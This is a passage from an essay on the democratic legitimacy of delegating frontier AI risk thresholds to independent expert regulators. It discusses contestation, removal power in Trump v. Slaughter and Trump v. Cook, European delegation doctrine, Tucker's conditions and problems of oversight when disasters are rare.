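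Contestation answers part of the objection. If a body publishes its reasons and a challenge can overturn them, people have some reason to expect that decisions they would find outrageous will not last. Goodin (2020) defends a middle position like this in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, and Lafont agrees that deference is not blind when people have any real reason to expect decisions to align with their views. But the less likely anyone is to bring a challenge, the weaker that reason is.

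Henry Richardson, another philosopher, thinks that agencies should argue openly about aims as well as means. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) he holds that they cannot avoid reasoning about aims, since statutes often set vague or conflicting ones and people often discover how much they want something only when they see what they must give up for it. An agency that claims to choose only the means hides these judgements from challenge. If Richardson is right, step 2 of the delegation argument is false as it stands, because the legislature leaves agencies more than a choice of means. Arguing openly about aims strengthens step 4, though, since people can dispute a value judgement once an official has written it down. It also makes the agency look more like an unelected legislature, which brings back Bellamy's objection.

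### A threshold that is too strict

Suppose an AI body sets a capability threshold so low that harmless models need expensive safeguards. The developers know the rule affects them, have lawyers and understand the evidence, so all three of Pettit's conditions are easy to meet.

An American food-safety case shows how such a challenge works. The Food and Drug Administration required fish smokers to heat their product enough to prevent botulism. Nova Scotia Food Products, which smoked whitefish, objected that this much heat would ruin the fish and make it unsellable. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule for two reasons that the judges could assess without knowing the right temperature: the agency had not disclosed the scientific data behind the rule, and it had not answered the company's objection.

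Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws the general lesson from this body of law that courts unable to judge whether an expert decision is correct can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not ones it thought up afterwards. His subject is handing governance tasks to AI systems, for which he takes agencies as the model. He suggests that an accountable human might still have to accept or reject a proposed threshold.

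Contestation may give AI developers too much influence over the rules. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models and can afford to dispute every detail. An expert body that expects only developers to sue may set a laxer threshold to avoid a lawsuit. Pettit compares citizens who contest decisions to editors, who control authors by making them cautious, but he assumed that the public as a whole would do the editing.

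### A threshold that is too lax

Now suppose the threshold is too high, or the body declines to set one. To use invented numbers, say a stricter threshold would cost five developers \$200 million each and reduce risk by an amount worth \$10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain \$3 billion and the firms would lose \$1 billion. Yet each firm would have reason to spend millions opposing the change, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon supporting it for \$10.

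Pettit takes this problem from the economist Mancur Olson and uses it to argue against leaving the siting of airports and prisons to lobbying. The problem applies equally to challenges before a regulator or a court. White (2014), in a survey of republican ideas of democracy, regards oligarchy as a constant risk in capitalist societies and wants institutions designed to counter it.

The law can make the imbalance worse. American federal courts grant standing, the legal right to bring a case, only to someone with a concrete injury of their own. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court remarked that people living next to a proposed dam could sue over a missing environmental study, but people at the other end of the country could not. An engineered epidemic could harm people anywhere, so nobody can point to that kind of proximity. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Court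 also held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulators should examine the policy an AI system embeds, including who gains and loses by it, and not mainly whether it violates someone's rights. A lax threshold, for example, violates no particular person's rights until something goes wrong.

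Diffuse groups do sometimes win. In 1981 the American road safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The people the requirement would have saved could not have known who they were, but State Farm, an insurance company, stood to pay for many of their injuries. It sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that the agency had failed to consider requiring airbags alone. An insurer could do the same for AI if it had to cover the damage from a misused model, though insurers tend to exclude the largest catastrophes. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court also let a state challenge a refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, but the state could point to coastline it was losing.

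Inaction is a problem for Pettit's theory as well as for the law. His editors can reject or amend a rule, but they cannot act on one that nobody has written. In his division of labour, elections guard against overlooked policies, and insulating a body from electoral politics weakens that check. A body that never sets a threshold may therefore escape both electoral control and contestation.

### Notice, reasons, standing and review

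To give people at risk anything like a developer's power to challenge, a threshold procedure would need more than the usual safeguards.

| | What a developer needs | What people at risk also need |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The draft threshold and the evidence for it | A plain account of the harm in question and how much of it the body would accept |
| Reasons | Why the body did not choose a laxer threshold | Why it did not choose a stricter one, or any at all |
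| Standing | The cost of complying is enough | A publicly funded advocate who need not show a personal injury |
| Review | A reviewer who sees the evidence and can send the decision back | The same reviewer, with power to set a deadline for an overdue decision |

Some evidence about dangerous capabilities would help an attacker, so the body cannot give full notice. It could publish its conclusions and let the advocate and the reviewer see the rest in confidence. Standing may also be an obstacle in the United States. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court required a concrete injury even though Congress had allowed "any person" to sue. A specialist tribunal outside the federal courts would not be bound by that rule.

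Timing may matter more than any of this. If a threshold lapses while developers challenge it, and the review takes a year, they avoid the threshold for that year even if the reviewer upholds it. It is safer to keep the threshold in force and decide quickly, although a mistaken threshold then delays useful models until the review ends.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes three principles that bear on these details. Integration means making AI rules in institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make them, so a threshold would be set by a legislature or through an agency's public rule-making, not by a company's policy. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people can learn to use, with plain language, stable categories and a log of changes. The AI Act's figure of $10^{25}$ operations is clear as a rule, but most people can't tell from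 it what the rule protects them from. Contestation means credible review by an impartial forum, with short published timelines, guaranteed access to the record for reviewers, and remedies that can change the rule. Abiri warns against appeals that are only for show, and cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions but depends on the company, which set it up.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful, whereas Pettit asks whether people actually control it. People can believe power is rightful without controlling it. Abiri cites research in China that found that orderly legal form, without rights guarantees or independent courts, made people see even online censorship as more legitimate. High public trust in an AI body would therefore not show that anyone could stop it.

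His test for contestation also starts from a person subject to a particular decision, such as a refused application, so it suits a developer better than a public at risk. His suggestion that anyone may petition for a change in the rules, and that the rule-maker must respond, is more useful for the public. He adds that silence should not count as a denial. But an unanswered petition about a threshold has the same effect as a denial because the old limit stays in place, so petitioners would need the right to go to the reviewer after a fixed time.

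Pettit's answer to lopsided lobbying was a deliberative poll, in which about 300 randomly chosen people study a question together before giving their opinions. The political theorist John McCormick's *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) went further and proposed a citizens' tribunate, chosen by lot and closed to the wealthy, with limited power to veto official acts. An AI version might be able to make the expert body reconsider a threshold. A panel chosen by lot is hard for either the government or the developers to pack, whereas a single advocate has to be appointed by an official.

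Elected officials could also guard against inaction without telling the body what to decide. A minister or parliamentary committee could have the power to require the body to publish a decision on a given capability by a given date. This would restore some of the electoral check on overlooked policies while keeping the body's choice of threshold insulated from politics. A minister who wanted no threshold would not use the power, so the petition route would have to stay open as well.

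## The objection that rule-makers must be removable by those who are elected

Contestation lets people change a regulator's decision but not remove the regulator, and many critics of independent agencies think a democracy needs both powers. They argue that public power belongs to the people, so everyone who exercises it must hold it through an unbroken chain that starts with the voters. Voters elect a president or parliament, who choose the heads of agencies, who direct the staff. Appointment alone is not enough, because an official with a fourteen-year term may still be in office a decade after voters have thrown out the government that chose her. Someone who answers to today's voters must be able to dismiss her. Insulation prevents this, so they conclude that an insulated body governs without the people's authority and that step 5 of the delegation argument is false.

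The objection applies even if the body's experts are right and publish excellent reasons, because elected officials still cannot remove them. It also conflicts directly with the argument from credible commitment, which holds that a government's promise is believable when the government cannot easily control the people who keep it. These critics object to that lack of control.

### A commissioner whom the president could not fire

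The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the objection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the 1914 statute that created it allowed a president to remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these faults, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

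She had a strong precedent in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had fired a Republican commissioner, William Humphrey, for similar reasons, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. The justices reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no part of the president's executive power. Courts at first applied the decision broadly to uphold removal protections for other multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

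Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. Its drafters could have chosen an executive council, as most states then had. They rejected that because, in Alexander Hamilton's words, having several executives "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". A president needs helpers, and James Madison told Congress in 1789 that the power to remove them preserves "the chain of dependence", in which the lowest officers depend on those above them, the highest depend on the president, and the president depends on the community.

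Roberts then had to show that the FTC belongs in this chain. The agency writes rules with the force of law, decides cases itself and sues companies, under some 80 statutes. He held that an agency is executing the law when it spells out what a vague phrase such as "unfair or deceptive" means, even if the work resembles legislating. An AI agency that turned a statutory duty of safety into capability thresholds would be doing the same kind of work.

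Most of this concerns what the American founders intended, which does not settle what democracy requires elsewhere. The part of the opinion that applies more widely is about blame. When one person is in charge, Roberts wrote, people know whom to thank and "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that insulating an agency from the president does not free it from politics and often just makes it more subservient to Congress. For this he cited an article that Elena Kagan wrote before she became a justice. (Kagan joined the dissent.)

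The argument from blame relies heavily on one vote. A voter who dislikes an AI threshold has one presidential ballot every four years, which must also cover war, taxes and everything else. A second-term president cannot stand again, so the last link in Madison's chain then depends on the president's concern for the party or for posterity. Still, a voter who cannot remove the regulator even indirectly has less control than this, unless some other channel makes up the difference.

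### The dissent and a worried concurrence

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority had misread the history. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. While urging the states to ratify it, Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent would be needed to "displace" officers. On her reading, Congress in 1789 decided only that the Senate had no say in removals and never considered whether a statute could limit the grounds for them. From 1887 on, Congress passed and presidents signed laws creating dozens of agencies whose leaders could be removed only on limited grounds. Roberts replied that a popular practice can still be unconstitutional, and that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot limit it at all.

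Sotomayor's democratic argument does not depend on that history. She wrote that accountability to the president is valuable, but so are continuity and impartial administration, and that different agencies may need different mixtures of the three. Elections still influenced the FTC when its commissioners were protected from removal at will. The president chose its chair, could influence its budget and could dismiss a commissioner for real misconduct, and its priorities shifted visibly under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. She concluded that the elected branches should make such trade-offs, since voters can hold them to account for those choices.

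The conclusion of Sotomayor's dissent matters most for step 5 because it describes another route from the voters to the regulator. Voters elect a legislature, which decides that an agency should be independent and can later reverse that decision. On this view, Slaughter's protection from removal was itself a democratic decision, and the Court overrode it. Roberts answered that by the same reasoning Congress could take over the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor pointed out that Congress had not done so with the environmental agency in more than ninety years, and thought courts could still step in if Congress obstructed the president's constitutional duties.

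Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but wrote separately about the consequences. He doubted that neutral experts had ever run these agencies. Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to the lumber industry and seems to have owed his post mostly to party loyalty. Gorsuch wrote that making policy, even when real experts do it, "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values". If setting AI thresholds also requires such tradeoffs, that counts against step 2, the claim that only a choice of means remains.

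Gorsuch also wrote that electoral accountability is a good thing but "cannot be the only thing". He worried that Congress had given these agencies sweeping powers on the understanding that no president would control them, as the president now does. Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority, but a president will usually veto any attempt to take it back, so recovering it may require two-thirds of both houses. Making regulators removable can therefore restore their accountability to voters, but it can also give one person power that nobody meant one person to have.

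### Why the central bank was different

On the same day, the Court voted five to four against letting Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), while her lawsuit continued (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). He had tried to fire her in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Roberts wrote this opinion too, holding in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that governors are entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that protecting them from dismissal without cause is constitutional. Only he and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

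If the chain of dependence were purely a democratic requirement, the Federal Reserve would be the hardest agency to exempt. Its governors serve fourteen-year terms, Congress does not control its budget, and representatives of privately owned regional banks help set its policy. Roberts justified the exception partly by pointing out that the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control.

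But he also gave a reason, which is an eighteenth-century version of the commitment argument. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. To restore its credit, it had to "tie its own hands" and give the power to create money to a bank it did not run. Hamilton later wanted private directors for the First Bank so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Roberts concluded from this that monetary policy should be free from political interference.

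That principle would naturally extend to any policy in which short-term temptation does similar damage. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why it should stop at monetary policy, and the *Slaughter* majority gave no democratic answer. It left room only for functions that American governments have traditionally handled outside the executive branch. The exception is therefore justified by a principle but limited to agencies with that history. Even the Federal Reserve's position is not entirely secure. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the justices left open how far the Federal Reserve may use executive powers while its governors are protected from removal. Those powers include imposing penalties of up to $1 million a day.

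The chain argument also overlooks a democratic control on both early banks, whose charters expired unless Congress renewed them. In 1832 Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal for the Second Bank, accusing it of making "the rich richer", and then easily won re-election. The voters in effect ended the bank's independence without Jackson having to dismiss its private directors. A country free to design its own AI body could likewise give it a fixed life, after which a new legislature would have to decide whether to continue it.

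### Germany's chain and Europe's limits on discretion

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires an uninterrupted "chain of legitimation" from the people to every official who exercises state authority, an idea that the constitutional scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde did much to develop. Part of the chain depends on who appointed the official. The other part concerns the content of decisions, which parliament controls through statutes and ministers control through instructions, for which they answer to parliament. The court asks whether the two parts together give enough legitimation, so a detailed statute can partly make up for a weak personal link. Independent agencies are a problem in Germany mainly because ministers cannot instruct them.

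Germany also makes an exception for central banking, but on clearer authority, because its elected representatives approved it, whereas in the United States the justices inferred it from the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Before Germany joined the euro, its parliament amended the constitution, by the required two-thirds majorities, to allow an independent European Central Bank. In its 1993 Maastricht judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted this departure from ordinary democratic principles, reasoning that an independent bank is better placed to protect the value of money. In 2014 it treated that justification as confined to monetary policy.

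The European Court of Justice is more willing to accept regulators whom elected officials cannot dismiss or instruct. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), it held that German data protection authorities had to be free of government supervision, rejecting Germany's argument that democracy required such supervision. The judges reasoned that parliament could still appoint the authorities' leaders, define their powers and require reports, and that courts could review the authorities' decisions.

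The Court of Justice limits how much discretion can be delegated. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged charges that two private-law bodies had calculated for the European Coal and Steel Community. The Court held that the Community's High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use judges can check against objective criteria. It could not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the responsible institution.

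Britain relied on *Meroni* when it challenged a power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. In 2014 the Court upheld the power. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and its measures lapsed unless it renewed them at least every three months. Deciding whether such a threat exists takes considerable judgement, so the ruling probably loosened the *Meroni* test.

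Under this approach, an expert body could restrict AI models that fail a specified test, but it probably could not decide for itself which dangers matter and how much of each to accept. A power to halt a model for three months after a defined warning sign would resemble ESMA's. Much depends on whether a legislature can define the warning sign precisely enough for judges to check it.

### Answering for decisions without the threat of dismissal

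The most direct reply to the objection is that officials can be accountable without being removable at will. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the standard account. An actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliamentary committee, court, auditor or professional body. The consequences need not include dismissal. A court can annul a rule, a legislature can cut an agency's powers, and a critical report can damage its leaders' reputations.

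On this view, the power to dismiss officials at will does not by itself make them accountable, and rules that protect them more can also require a fuller account of what they did. Slaughter lost her job without anyone asking her to explain a decision, whereas Cook has a right to hear the evidence against her and reply before the president decides whether to remove her.

Bovens's condition about consequences still gives the critics some support. Without consequences, accountability would be little more than publishing information, and a regulator near the end of a long term may not be much troubled by a hostile hearing. Courts and committees are also better at catching errors than at changing policy. If voters elect a government that wants to accept less risk from AI than the last one did, no court will overturn the regulator's decisions as long as they are lawful and well argued. The government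 must pass a new law, replace the regulator or wait.

How serious this objection is depends on what the regulator decides. If the legislature has set the acceptable risk and the body only works out which test results exceed it, a new government has little reason to replace the experts, because it can change their mandate instead. If the body chooses the acceptable risk itself, voters who cannot remove its leaders have lost control of a political choice. The critics have shown that someone elected must be able to change that choice, but dismissing the leaders is only one way to do so. Germany's economics minister, for example, can override merger decisions but must justify doing so in public. A similar power over AI rules would also give voters someone to blame.

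### What an American AI body can still be

Under the Supreme Court's ruling, Congress can no longer use an ordinary statute to create a federal AI regulator on the old FTC model, though the legal position varies with the regulator's task.

| Task | Can Congress protect the people who do it from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Heading an agency that sets binding thresholds, licenses models or fines developers | No |
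| Studying AI models and advising Congress, with no power over developers | Probably |
| Judging appeals against thresholds in a specialist tribunal | The Court left this open |
| Testing models as civil servants inside an agency | Older precedents allow it, but they may not last |

Congress could protect an advisory body's leaders from removal, because Roberts accepted that it may set up independent agencies to assist with its own work, provided they exercise no executive power. Such a body could recommend a threshold for Congress to enact. If it forced developers to hand over their models so it could check their compliance with the law, it would look much more like the FTC. Roberts expressly left open the tenure of judges on bodies such as the Tax Court, so a court would still have to decide whether members of an AI tribunal could have secure terms.

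Technical staff still have some protection from removal, but it may not last. An 1886 precedent lets Congress shield lower-ranking officers. Jones Day observes that the ruling does not directly address these officers or ordinary civil servants but makes it easier to argue that they too are removable. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language about the president's power over subordinates is "extraordinarily broad". Gorsuch noted that the government had already moved tens of thousands of posts into a category without the usual protections.

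Congress could still require a multimember commission, technical qualifications, staggered terms and seats for both parties, but these now protect an agency's independence much less. A president can defeat a two-party rule by firing one party's members, which is how the FTC was left with only two commissioners, both Republicans. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an obvious model for an AI regulator, is among the agencies that Justice Sotomayor expected to lose their independence. The ruling concerns federal officers, so states can organise their own regulators under their own constitutions.

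The detail of the statute therefore matters more than before. If the statute left the decision to officials, a president who disliked a halt could dismiss the people who ordered it. If Congress had written the threshold and the halt into the statute, the president could not lawfully cancel the halt by changing the staff, although officials who feared for their jobs might be slow to enforce it. Gorsuch also wants the courts to enforce limits on how much lawmaking Congress may delegate, so a law that merely told an agency to keep AI "safe" might be vulnerable on that ground too.

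## Conditions for legitimate delegation, applied to frontier AI risk

The Supreme Court relied on history to treat the Federal Reserve differently from the FTC, but history gives little guidance about a new kind of body. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, had already proposed a general test for legitimate delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). The test applies only to fully independent agencies, because an agency that politicians can steer from day to day already has some democratic legitimacy. Tucker calls an agency independent only if its leaders control their policy tools, have secure jobs and do not depend on a yearly budget vote. By this definition the FTC was not independent even before the ruling, because Congress votes on its budget every year.

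### Tucker's seven conditions

Tucker would have a legislature create such a body only after wide public debate, and only if seven conditions hold. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them from his book. In substance they are:

1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. The government has trouble committing credibly to a settled policy.
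4. There is good reason to expect the policy tools to work, and a community of relevant experts exists outside the agency.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or that materially shift political power.
6. The legislature, through its committees, can oversee how the agency does its job and, separately, whether the whole arrangement is working.
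7. Society can bestow the esteem or prestige that helps bind the agency's leaders to the goal.

Like Majone, Tucker bases the case for delegation on credible commitment rather than expertise, because experts could publish advice for politicians instead (*Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, The Regulatory Review, 2018). Most areas of government have commitment problems, so he adds the other conditions to limit which areas qualify.

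The conditions about goals and preferences exist because a promise to pursue a vague goal binds nobody. In an article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Tucker gives the example of bank regulation, where a rule that banks hold capital worth a stated percentage of their assets is easy to check, but a rule that they hold enough to stay safe leaves nearly everything to the regulator. He accepts that officials need discretion over their tools, but he wants their objective to be as easy to check as the percentage. A precise objective also prevents a new government from changing the policy just by appointing different people.

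The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, observes that delegating a goal people still disagree about "merely relocates" the issue and damages the legitimacy of better-founded delegations. Tucker considers public preferences broadly settled on financial stability but not on environmental policy.

### When officials do better than politicians

Tucker's condition about esteem is meant to explain why officials whom nobody can easily dismiss would stick to their mandate. He took it partly from a model by two economists. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), assume that politicians want to be re-elected, while senior officials want other professionals to think them able. The result of a policy is

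$$y = \theta + a + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the policymaker's ability, $a$ is effort and $\varepsilon$ is luck. Observers see only the result. An official works hard because a better result makes observers raise their estimate of $\theta$. A politician only has to do well enough to win, so a result far above that level earns nothing extra.

If ability varies widely among the people who might do the job, results reveal more about ability, so officials work harder to look capable. Politicians work less hard, because effort is less likely to decide whether they are re-elected. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials suit difficult technical tasks and politicians suit tasks that depend mainly on effort.

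Luck weakens the incentives of both, and Alesina and Tabellini say that it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Their formulas suggest something stronger. If effort costs half its square and both value their rewards equally, the effort levels are

$$a_{\text{official}} = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad a_{\text{politician}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}}$$

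where $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of ability and luck. Set the variance of ability at 1. Without luck, the official's effort is 1 and the politician's is 0.40. When luck varies as much as ability, the figures are 0.50 and 0.28. When the variance of luck is nine times as large, they are 0.10 and 0.13, and the politician works harder. The crossing point depends on how much each of them values the reward, but the official's lead always shrinks as luck matters more. This is bad news for delegating the prevention of rare disasters, because a year without one is mostly luck.

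Alesina and Tabellini have a partial answer. Professional peers can judge an official's technical work better than voters can judge a politician's, so peers are less likely to mistake luck for skill. This requires suitable peers.

The model also covers redistribution. Suppose a policymaker divides a cake among three voters. A politician who needs two votes gives two voters half each and the third nothing. An official whose instructions require fairness gives each a third. People who do not know in advance which voter they will be should prefer the official. If the official has no such instructions, the division could be arbitrary, and cautious voters may prefer the politician, who at least gives two of them a share. In India, an expert Finance Commission and a Planning Commission that included politicians both distributed money among the states. A study that Alesina and Tabellini cite found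 that the expert body's transfers matched stated equity goals better.

This challenges both Tucker and Majone, who reserved redistribution for politicians. Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians almost never delegate it because deciding who gets what helps them stay in office.

### An independent tax authority

The economist Alan Blinder had often defended the Federal Reserve's independence on the grounds that monetary policy is technical, takes a long time to work and hurts before it helps. In *Is Government Too Political?*, published in 1997, soon after he served as the Fed's vice chairman, he noted that the same is true of tax policy, which Congress keeps for itself.

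Blinder asked how far a decision depends on technical rather than value judgements, how far ahead it must look, and whether it affects most people alike or helps some identifiable groups and harms others. He called the last of these "a genuine dilemma". Lobbying does most damage when the winners and losers are identifiable, which is a reason to delegate to experts, but deciding who should win also takes the most value judgement, which is a reason to leave the decision to politicians.

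Blinder proposed that Congress decide whether to tax income or consumption, which activities to encourage and how the burden should fall on rich and poor, while an independent authority wrote the details. Congress could give the authority limited powers, or vote yes or no on its whole package without amending it, much as it had voted on a commission's list of military bases to close. Blinder wanted elected politicians to appoint the authority's leaders and be able to take its powers back, and he wanted the authority to explain its reasoning in more detail than the Federal Reserve did.

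A package vote could work for AI thresholds, with experts drafting the full set and a legislature voting on it as a whole. But if rejecting the package leaves no thresholds at all, legislators may accept choices they dislike, which gives the drafters much of the power.

Tucker rejects Blinder's example of a tax authority because he counts tax among the policies that involve big distributional choices. They disagree over whether a legislature can make such choices in general terms and leave only the details to experts. Blinder conceded that scientific evidence is rarely conclusive and that experts' political views colour their judgement. In a later article, *Worlds Apart*, Blinder (2026) urges economists to care more about fairness and to settle for improving the details of policies that politicians shape. He does not return to the tax authority.

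### Whether central banks pass the distributive test

Majone's line between efficiency and redistribution is hard to apply, because nearly every gain in efficiency leaves someone worse off. Blinder's 2026 article describes a tax break that gives 10 people \$1 million each and costs 20 million people \$1 each. Abolishing it would be an efficiency gain of \$10 million for society, but ten people would each lose \$1 million. A regulator could therefore pass only the looser version of Majone's test, which depends on how large such side effects are.

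Central banks may fail even the looser version. Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, argues that monetary policy now has significant distributive consequences. Huge bond purchases, for example, tend to raise the price of assets that richer households own. If independent agencies may not make distributive choices, he reasons, central banks would have to lose their independence. He thinks that would be as undesirable as leaving the consequences unchecked, so he proposes changing the institutions around the bank instead. Dietsch (2020), in *Legitimacy Challenges to Central Banks*, adds that monetary policy also has unintended effects on the environment.

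Jens van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, agrees that after 2008 central bankers moved far beyond their earlier tools, goals and expertise. But he argues that a government may in principle delegate even political choices, provided that doing so serves its ultimate economic aims. This would relax Tucker's condition considerably. It also makes step 1 of the delegation argument more important, because nobody can tell whether delegation serves a government's aims unless the government can state them.

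Tucker answers that legislators should build any major distributive effects into the delegation, so that officials do not choose them. A parliament that adopts an inflation target knowing that it will sometimes hurt borrowers has made that choice itself. This is convincing for effects legislators can foresee, but few of them foresaw bond-buying on the scale that followed 2008. For such cases Tucker wants the body to consult elected politicians before it uses lawful powers in ways nobody had contemplated, and he thinks the ECB should have done so. This rule would be harder to apply to AI, where new uses and dangers appear often.

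### Three policies compared

The table adds to Tucker's list the question of whether a mistake can be undone, because Blinder's safeguards depend on politicians being able to correct an expert body's decisions.

| Condition | Monetary policy | Nuclear safety | Frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal the legislature can check afterwards | Met | Partly met | Not met for catastrophes, possible for safeguards |
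| Settled public preferences | Mostly met | Partly met | Not met |
| A commitment problem | Met | Met | Met |
| Tools that work | Mostly met | Mostly met | Partly met |
| Experts outside the regulated firms | Met | Mostly met | Partly met |
| No big distributive or value choices | Partly met | Partly met | Not met for the level of a limit |
| A legislature able to oversee the body | Met | Mostly met | Not yet met |
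| Peers whose esteem rewards loyalty to the mandate | Met | Mostly met | Doubtful |
| Mistakes can be undone | Mostly met | Partly met | Depends on how the developer releases the model |

Monetary policy scores well partly because Tucker had central banks in mind when he wrote the list. But Money and Banking, which applied his conditions to American financial agencies, judged the Federal Reserve's newer tools to be less well understood than its older ones and more likely to have distributional effects. It also found the Fed's work on financial stability harder to monitor than its work on inflation.

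Monetary policy, nuclear safety and frontier AI regulation all have a commitment problem. Politicians may allow cheap credit, keep an unsafe reactor running to avoid power cuts, or permit a popular but dangerous AI model, all for much the same reasons.

### Checking the goal when disasters are rare

A legislature can compare inflation with its target every month, but nuclear safety is harder to check. Suppose a country with 50 reactors accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a severe accident at each one. If the regulator meets that standard, the chance of 20 years without an accident is about 90 per cent. If the actual risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 37 per cent. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of good regulation, though legislators can also look at faults and near misses, which are much more common than accidents.

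Suppose a legislature accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, but lax rules allow a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99 per cent under the legislature's standard and 90 per cent under the lax rules. Legislators would therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without a catastrophe about whether the rules met their standard, and waiting for a catastrophe to find out would defeat the purpose of the rules.

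Legislators could instead check something closer to the regulator's work. For financial stability, Tucker suggests that politicians approve a degree of resilience and judge supervisors by whether core services would survive a crisis. An AI law could require safeguards to stop a stated share of hired testers' attempts to get help with a weapon. Legislators could check that figure every year, but it would cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

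Current tests may not support even this much. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, find "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks saturate when models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Testers do not report the uncertainty in their results, and a model's certificate may be out of date after the next update. They recommend certifying a developer's processes, monitoring continuously, and openly admitting that early results are provisional. A legislature can check whether a developer follows a process, but the process may not make the model safe.

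Secrecy makes oversight harder. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime because supervisors will not publish a bank's condition, so legislators cannot judge their work until a bank fails. An AI body with secret findings about weapons would have the same problem, unless a legislative committee with security clearance and its own technical staff could see the evidence. The American Interest reports that Tucker wants the legislature to plan its monitoring when it creates the body, and to object publicly if the body fails. Few legislatures are ready to do that for AI, though it is within their power.

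### Experts outside the companies

University economists, former officials and financial analysts scrutinize central banks and can rerun much of their analysis from public data. Nuclear engineers work in universities, national laboratories and navies as well as for power companies. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom previously advised American government agencies on AI, write that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into the private sector.

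Outside experts also need access to the models. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. A computer scientist who doubts a company's safety test usually cannot repeat it on an unreleased model, whereas an economist who doubts a central bank's forecast can build another. Governments, non-profit organisations and universities do have evaluators, so the condition is partly met, but how well they can work depends largely on the companies.

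This also weakens the incentive that Alesina and Tabellini's model relies on. If most of regulators' professional peers work for the companies they regulate, and their future job offers come from there, they may want to impress the people they are supposed to oversee, though some researchers at those companies would admire a strict regulator. Nguyen and colleagues propose stable careers for evaluators, conflict-of-interest rules and multiyear agreements that tie companies' funding to access. They would also bar AI companies from paying for the work of defining "safe". They cite as a warning the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms whose debts they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

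A legislature could fix the access problem fairly quickly by law, but training enough independent experts would take years. Until then, a body insulated from politicians could still depend on the industry.

### Who gains and who loses from a limit

Majone's test partly supports delegation here. Most of the harm from a misused model falls on people other than its developer, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. A limit could correct this market failure.

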